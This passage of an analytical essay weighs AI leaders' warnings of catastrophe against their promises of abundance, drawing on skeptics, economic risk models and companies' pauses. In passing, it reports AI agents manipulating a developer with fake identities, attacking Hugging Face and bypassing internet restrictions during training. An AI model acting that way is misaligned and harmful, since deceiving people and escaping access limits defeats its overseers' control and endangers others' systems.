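Altman fits this account from 2015 to 2025, except in the spring of 2023, when he signed the statement on extinction. He does not fit it in 2026, when he became gloomier while OpenAI kept growing. A critic who attributes his earlier optimism to the company's growth also has to explain this change.

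Amodei doesn't fit the claim that the leaders changed their minds. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023 and at 25% in 2025, and by 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down. His most hopeful essay, published in the middle of this period, described the good outcome without lowering his estimate of the bad one. Musk doesn't fit the claim either, though by July 2025 he had become more resigned to the danger.

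Sundar Pichai of Google has gone back and forth on AI's risks. In April 2023 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI is that at some point humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". The program's voice-over narrowed this to disinformation and fake images. In February 2025 he said the biggest risk could be missing out, and later that year he called the underlying risk "pretty high".

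Satya Nadella of Microsoft may be the leader who moved fastest from worry to hope. In about four months of 2023, he went from calling runaway AI a real problem to saying he was not at all worried about human-level AI. He could have believed both throughout, since human-level AI that stays under control isn't runaway AI. By September 2026 he was backing the idea of rules to manage the risks of the most advanced AI. Hassabis's signature in 2023 and conditional promise in 2025 are too little evidence to show whether his beliefs changed.

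## The case that warnings and promises share an exaggerated belief in AI's power

Some critics think AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe and promises of abundance are consistent, but both depend on AI soon having the power to change the world, which these critics doubt. Similarly, an alchemist who falsely believes he can turn lead into gold can promise that nobody will be poor again and warn that gold coins will soon be worthless, since both follow from his belief.

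Some critics argue that AI won't be powerful enough to cause catastrophe or create abundance, or won't be for decades, which would make the leaders wrong. Others argue that the belief in such power comes from an ideology, or that repeating it brings companies money and influence. That might explain why leaders hold the belief or say they do, but it wouldn't show that the belief is false.

### AI as a normal technology

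The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case that the belief is wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as something like a separate species. The word "normal" has caused some confusion, because they expect AI to transform society. In a keynote in July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, put it on the scale of the industrial revolution. What the two men deny is that it will do this within a few years, or that people need drastic measures to keep control of it. (Some skeptics dislike the label for other reasons. The education writer Audrey Watters rejected it in a talk on 23 November, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).)

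Narayanan describes four stages by which AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products such as coding assistants, and early users try these out. Finally, whole industries reorganize to use the technology well, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried only replacing their steam engines with electric power, and it didn't work. The gains came after they reorganized their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired people, which took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

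If he is right, the dates that Altman and Amodei attached to their promises are much too early.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against catastrophe is less decisive. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect human workers to spend more and more of their time controlling AI. But they describe this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it, and we can infer little from a median about how likely the extremes are. Someone could agree with them about the median, giving a normal future a 60% chance and catastrophe a 15% chance, and still sign the 2023 statement.

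Suppose their argument persuades the forecaster from the switch model to lower her probability that very powerful AI will arrive from 85% to 20%, while her view of alignment stays the same. Her probability of catastrophe then falls from 25% to about 6%, and her probability of abundance falls from 60% to about 14%. She should now promise very little, but a 6% chance of catastrophe is still well worth warning about.

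Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", and he argues that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. But an AI system could escape human control without first taking everyone's job. Altman and Amodei are warning about roughly the case that Narayanan sets aside.

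### Doubting only the promise, or only the warning

Slow adoption may hold back the benefits of AI much more than the dangers. Before AI can save a hospital's patients, the hospital has to buy it, test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. A criminal who wants help writing malicious software can skip all of that.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a commentator who holds roughly this view. He thinks the economy so far looks as it would if AI were a "normal" technology, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would let governments restrict what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient to attacks. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks stand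 between more capable AI and its effects, "both good and bad".

Who is right depends on how much an attacker needs besides the AI itself. Making a biological weapon takes materials and a laboratory, but breaking into a computer may take little more than an internet connection. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes an Anthropic agent that, during an unusually permissive security test, invented fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted, and the incident was far from a civilizational catastrophe, but the attempt didn't require anyone to redesign a factory first. For cyberattacks at least, the commentator's argument seems stronger.

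Other skeptics accept the promise but reject the warning. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the argument that AI will destroy humanity becomes much more plausible if "destroy" is replaced with "save". Its main example is that an AI able to design deadly viruses might also design a universal vaccine against them. But an AI that could do that would be very powerful, so anyone who makes this argument accepts much of what the leaders believe. The argument also works only if the vaccine arrives in time, and a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics to reach billions of people, while one person can release a virus.

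### Ideology and influence

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the belief that AI will transform the world to a family of movements in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The initials stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres connect these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They place people who dread superintelligence and people who want to hasten it in the same tradition, because both expect it to determine humanity's fate.

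Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report the usual reply that the acronym combines distinct ideas. They add that even the critics who use it acknowledge uncertainty about how far AI developers endorse these ideas. A belief can also be true whatever its origins. Johannes Kepler's astronomy owed something to a mystical reverence for the sun, but he was right that the planets move in ellipses. The origins of a leader's belief still affect how much weight it should carry with others. If Altman would have believed in superintelligence whatever the evidence, his belief gives other people little reason to share it.

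The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims but predicts harms instead of the promised benefits. Bristow and colleagues trace a related term, "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have", to the historian David Brock. Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists who repeat companies' claims, whereas the AI leaders make both the claims and the criticism themselves.

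Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar complaint in *The AI Con* (2025), treating predictions of paradise and doom as two forms of the same hype. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction may benefit companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting recruits and investors, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. It might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, stresses authority more than money, and objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

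Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that talk of extinction increases hype or investment. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.) Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they think it is simpler to explain both the money and the fear as responses to ChatGPT, and they say there is no evidence that the fear brought in the money. Their argument shows that timing alone doesn't prove the warnings increased investment, but it doesn't rule out an effect, since investors could have been impressed by both the product and the warnings.

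They also point out that tobacco and energy executives have tended to play down the dangers of what they sell. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette a better product, whereas an AI system capable of taking over the world would presumably also be good at ordinary work such as accounting.

The warnings may be true even if they help companies. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. People who warn of catastrophe and people who promise abundance agree that AI will be powerful, and their agreement is hardly a reason to think they are exaggerating.

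Many people who believe in AI's power have no company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticize the industry freely, and that academics and politicians signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. Most of the AI Impacts respondents don't run companies either. They may enjoy thinking that their field is important, but they have much less to gain from that belief than a chief executive does. Hope and fear also appear together in newspapers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles that found growing concern about losing control of AI as well as hopes for healthcare.

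Arguments from motive can be made just as easily against the skeptics. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may be so, but this wish is no more an objection to their essay than an interest in his company's share price is to Amodei's.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

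Another complaint is that the exaggeration does damage even if nobody profits from it, because people who worry about extinction stop worrying about biased algorithms and fake videos. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

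The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not the effects of years of such headlines or how a legislature with limited time divides its attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite the example of California Governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. If fear of extinction had displaced all other concerns among California's politicians, he would more likely have done the opposite.

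### What the leaders' own writing can show

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) searched the writing of AI leaders for excessive trust in technology. The study covers 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. It includes only blog posts, newspaper articles and book chapters of at least 750 words. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified.

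Pérez-Urbina labeled sentences by function, such as predicting a utopia, presenting technology as the engine of progress, admitting a risk or dismissing one. He counted the labels per thousand words and gave double weight to those he considered most important. Each text's score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against it.

Ten of the 14 texts both predict something close to utopia and treat technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen admit some risk, then manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favors technology. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* admits no risks. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" scores strongly for the doctrine, while Amodei's November 2023 remarks on safety policy score strongly against it. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" optimism because it pairs very large hopes with solutions that aren't purely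 technological.

These results show that the leaders differ a good deal, but they are a poor test of whether warnings and promises share an exaggerated belief in AI's power. The scoring system counts predicting a utopia for the doctrine and admitting a risk against it, so a leader who says that AI will cure every disease or kill everyone might score near zero despite having great faith in what AI can do. The system also counts every technological solution as a point for the doctrine, although alignment is partly a technical problem and may need one.

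Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Two texts per author are weak evidence of a trend, and Altman's two appeared only two months apart. Pérez-Urbina cautions that the differences may reflect the audience or the occasion, and that the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs.

Salla Westerstrand and colleagues used a different method in *Talking Existential Risk into Being* (2024). They examined the public argument that AI could surpass human intelligence and wipe out humanity, and judged it by four standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people who speak in good faith claim that their statements are true, that they mean them, that they are morally justified in making them, and that they are being clear. The paper found problems on all four standards. Sincerity is the hardest to judge from a text. A close reader can show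 that Altman left out a danger or that Amodei included an "if", but a writer who didn't believe the argument could publish exactly the same essay as one who did.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that the more he talks to people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he thinks a real commitment to futurist ideas drives their riskier behavior. He blames that commitment for the attack on Hugging Face, because he thinks OpenAI ran reckless experiments to pass a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He acknowledges that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may also have played a part. If Newport is right, the leaders sincerely believe their warnings and promises but are mistaken about both.

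### The evidence so far

Newport asserts that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations are still missing. A reader objected in the comments that during 2026 AI had gone from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, to solving all of it. That slightly overstates the result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that uses features OpenAI designed. But the best score in March was about 0.5%, so even 62.7% is a very large gain in six months. Another reader replied that such tests are self-contained and don't measure raw intelligence. That is a fair point, but someone who uses it to dismiss every test AI passes can't learn anything from the results.

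Progress on open-ended work has been slower. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list the study under the heading that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" is sensible because the study covers only two cases. *Der Spiegel* (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang on the claim that AI already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. He says this isn't recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which parts of the code to improve and have to check the results line by line. METR's November report on this question still alarmed many people who follow the subject.

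The economic effects of AI are smaller than its technical gains might suggest. Anthis and colleagues describe a possible "productivity paradox" like that of the 1970s and 1980s, when computers spread long before output rose much. One bottleneck may be the people who use AI. Anthis and colleagues cite a review of dozens of experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't measure how more capable systems have affected jobs since.

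None of this settles the dispute, because both sides expected roughly what has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor always thought models would improve quickly and the economy slowly, and Amodei also expects banks and manufacturers to lag behind. If a believer in superintelligence by 2030 had put the chance of an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 at 80%, and Narayanan and Kapoor had put it at 95%, seeing such an economy would favor their view by only about 1.2 to 1. Evidence on whether AI can take over AI research would be much more informative, since that is where the two views disagree most. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of a single model, GPT-5.

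AI's slow economic effects are stronger evidence against the promises than against the warnings, because a catastrophe might require only that a few laboratories build something they can't control.

### If the belief is false

If AI turns out to be much less powerful than the leaders expect, their warnings and promises could both be wrong and still be consistent with each other. Showing that Altman and Amodei exaggerate AI's power therefore doesn't show that they contradict themselves, and works better as a defence against that charge.

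A leader who comes to doubt AI's power should soften both the warning and the promise. If he doubts only that institutions will adopt AI quickly, he can withdraw the promise, or at least its date, without changing the warning.

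## Whether building AI is consistent with the stated risks

Even if the leaders mean both their warnings and their promises, they still need a reason to build the technology they warn about. One suggestion is that they are hedging, which can mean either allowing for both outcomes or acting to limit the loss if the bad one comes. A farmer who tells his family that there is a 30% chance of drought has hedged only in the first sense. If he also digs a well, he has hedged in the second. If he instead borrows money to plant another field, he will lose more in a drought than if he had done nothing.

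Building AI faster is like planting the second field. Someone with a two-peaked forecast gains from speed if AI goes well, but speed does nothing for them if it goes badly, and it leaves less time to find faults. (Shares in an AI company could protect their owner against losing a job to AI, but they pay nothing after extinction.)

Safety research, delay and insurance may be real hedges. Safety research and delay mostly make a disaster less likely rather than less harmful, but, like the well, they are most valuable if the danger is real. Delay helps only if people use the time. Insurance is useful only for disasters that both the victim and the insurer survive, such as a large cyberattack.

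In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much safety work would be worth paying for. He starts from the amounts people already pay to avoid small risks of death, which imply that avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, which Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

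### How much risk the benefits could justify

The simplest defence of building AI is that the benefits are worth the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that he had survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Whether benefits like these can justify a chance of extinction is partly a matter of arithmetic, which Jones (2023) modelled in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

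In the simple version, a society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Four quantities matter:

- *g*, the growth in consumption while the AI runs, which Jones sets at 10% a year;
- *δ*, the chance each year that the AI kills everyone, which he sets at 1% or 2% (he says these values are made up);
- *v*, the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today;
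- *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make a life.

The society should keep using AI until *v* = *g*/*δ*. Each additional year of AI brings growth of *g* but carries a chance *δ* of extinction, and *v* rises because people have more to lose as they get richer. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, the society should stop when *v* reaches 10. With *γ* at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it takes four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If *δ* is 2% instead, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below *v*'s starting value of 6, so the society should never turn the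 AI on.

Jones's second version is closer to the leaders' situation. In it, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and anyone who survives enjoys the benefits. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Fast growth" means 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI, and "longer lives" means that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | Fast growth | Fast growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
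|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying, so a life worth 7 a year is worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350, in total. Without AI, ordinary growth of 2% would slowly raise the value of a year toward 7 anyway, and the total is 350 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. Infinite consumption is therefore only slightly better than carrying on as usual, and the most risk worth taking for it is 1 − 325/350, or about 7%.

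Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. If AI halves the yearly chance of dying, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and the good outcome is worth 7 ÷ 0.015, or 467. The acceptable risk rises to 1 − 325/467, or about 30%.

What a leader promises affects how much risk he can justify. Musk puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, and he promised Sunak a high income for everyone. If *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite income can't justify that risk. Amodei's hope of doubling the human lifespan could justify a risk as high as his 25% estimate, but much of that justification depends on one of the weakest arguments in *Machines of Loving Grace*. If powerful AI arrives and makes people richer without greatly reducing deaths, this defence fails for anyone who puts the chance of extinction above a few percent.

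*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports Jones on how much *γ* matters. It finds that when *γ* is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

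A bigger limitation is that the model compares building AI now with never building it. Jones acknowledges that it leaves out safety spending and delay. In his case with infinite consumption and longer lives, if the risk is 20%, building now is worth 0.8 × 467, or about 373. Waiting two years and then taking the same risk is worth about 370, after accounting for the people who die in the meantime. The delay therefore loses about 3, while each percentage point of risk removed adds more than 4. So even on assumptions very favorable to building, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to 19%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added pauses to Jones's model more formally. According to a correction from August 2025, its original code had missed some cases in which the best pause is longer than zero.

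The size of the benefits may therefore justify building AI eventually, but it's a poor reason to build it quickly.

### Whether others would build it anyway

AI leaders usually defend building AI quickly by pointing to their rivals. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

A high p(doom) can be compatible with building AI if the company's participation adds little to the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a company stays out and 21% if it takes part. Its leader can think the world is in grave danger and still count only one percentage point of risk against the decision to take part.

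Every company can reason this way. Five companies might each add only one percentage point to the risk, given what the other four are doing, even though the risk would almost disappear if all five stopped. Similarly, people who fish a lake until it is empty can each truthfully say that the others would have caught the fish anyway. The argument can still be true, but a leader who builds only because others would should be eager for rules that bind everyone, because such rules would remove the reason to race without putting the leader's company behind.

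The argument is also stronger about whether someone will build superintelligence than about when. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training on those models' answers without permission. If those measures would slow China down, some of its progress depends on American companies, so slower American progress would probably slow China too.

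Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts part of the argument but draws a different conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree partly about how much time is needed, since Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are needed, far more than America's lead would provide.

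How rivals respond when one company slows down is the best evidence of whether they would build AI at full speed regardless. If they slow down too, or fail to catch up, they weren't going to. If they use the time to overtake that company, the argument that they would build anyway will look stronger.

### Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk

Amodei makes the more ambitious claim that the world is safer because Anthropic exists. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, a company that builds AI carefully can induce others to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

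In one example he gives, many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Companies can also copy published safety techniques, and detailed risk reports help the public judge every company.

Some evidence suggests that one AI company's safety commitments can influence another's. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

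The claim is about the net effect, though, and a careful company also makes the race faster. Suppose the risk would be 25% without the company, its good example lowers that by 8 points, and the faster race adds 3. The total is then 20%. If the faster race adds 10 points instead, the total rises to 27%, even if all the company's safety practices are as good as it says. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards standards that he considers "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's concession in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have some of the good influence with less of the acceleration.

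Good safety techniques can also encourage people to take more risk, just as better brakes encourage some drivers to go faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than is best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. It would be less credible if rivals copied Anthropic's products but not its precautions, or if Anthropic dropped its precautions to keep up with them. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that others would build AI anyway, because a company that can influence how its rivals build AI can probably also influence how fast they build it. Amodei seems to have accepted this in September, when he asked the whole industry to slow down.

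### People who never agreed to the risk

Even if building AI is a good gamble for humanity on average, a few executives are taking it on behalf of everyone else. A climber may accept a one-in-ten chance of death to reach a summit, but he may not impose that risk on a stranger. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, feels he is in the stranger's position. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he reaches 65.

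In Jones's model, people with different values of *γ* should accept different levels of risk even if they agree on every probability. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Jones as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Poor people may also be more willing than rich ones, since an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them.

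One reply is that people often impose risks on strangers without their permission. Anyone who drives to work, for example, might kill a pedestrian. Societies allow this because the risk on each trip is tiny and the law limits how people drive. No regulator would let an airline fly a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, however cheap the tickets were. The reply would be a good one if the right choices made the risks of AI "very small", as Amodei thinks they could, but it doesn't justify imposing the 25% risk he estimated in 2025.

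A more interesting reply is that everyone is going to die anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. If a woman has 40 years left but would live another 400 after a successful operation, she gains years on average as long as her chance of dying in surgery is below 90%. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake.

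Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but surgery requires the patient's consent. A dying man of 80 and a healthy woman of 20 might answer differently, and she might refuse because she cares more about her future grandchildren than about living to 400. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, a reader similarly objected that ordinary people have preferences and values that a count of life-years leaves out. The reply was that the paper examines only one component of a plausible moral view. Bostrom's argument therefore shows that many people might have reason to agree to the operation, but they haven't yet agreed to it.

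Defenders of building AI can also point out that not building it harms people who didn't agree to that either. A long delay could mean many more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died a few years before there was a cure. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save him, but the harm from delay still matters.

Since unanimous consent is impossible, a public decision is probably the best substitute. Amodei wrote in September that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and in November he proposed letting the government block the training of dangerous models. Such a law would be a reasonable answer to the objection, but until one exists, he and his rivals are taking the risk without a public decision.

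### What Anthropic did

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous models, included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

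Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did at about the time its leader was warning of "existential danger". The withdrawal fits the argument that others would build AI anyway, because a pause that only hands the lead to a more careless company might raise the risk. It is harder to square with the claim that Anthropic leads by example, since the promise was an example rivals could have followed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's offer that June to slow down if every rival did. It calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival would always refuse.

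*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the dangers of the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, building then and slowing down now are consistent.

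He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but couldn't remove findings for being unfavorable. Infobae objects that letting others watch isn't the same as slowing down, which depended on rivals, treaties and an exemption from American antitrust law.

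Two months after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, his company was evidently moving faster than before. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

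The second part of the essay, on 30 November, went further, saying that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks, that smaller research projects continued, and that the company would wait longer if its security and alignment weren't good enough by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, a pause that Amodei said had led to "costly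 delays".

Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company, and to let a government agency extend it. The aim is to stop recursive self-improvement from running without humans, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

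Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese ones are usually 6 to 12 months behind. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. But he estimates that a 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it from now on, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a period of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

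Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is considering what the delay costs Anthropic and Lifland is considering its effect on everyone else. A delay can be a costly signal, meaning one that would be expensive for someone insincere to send, and still offer little protection against the risk.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that the delay did little harm, because an index provider was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy. Still, Tech Trenches is right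 that outsiders can't yet check the dates. A January start confirmed by evaluators, or a further delay while rivals pulled ahead, would be more convincing.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did

OpenAI gave up more, but after things had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns,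 according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

None of these steps depended on a rival's actions or a law, and shelving a new model is expensive. But OpenAI's pauses tell us little about how likely Altman thinks extinction is, because the company had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop agents that were breaking into other people's computers. A car maker can likewise recall a model with faulty brakes without believing that cars threaten civilization. Anthropic's delay was smaller, but Amodei says no incident prompted it. If his account is accurate, the delay is better evidence that he believes the warnings. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay. The proposal has not yet required OpenAI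 to give anything up.

| Step | Cost to the company | Depends on rivals or law? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Privacy, and possibly bad publicity | No |
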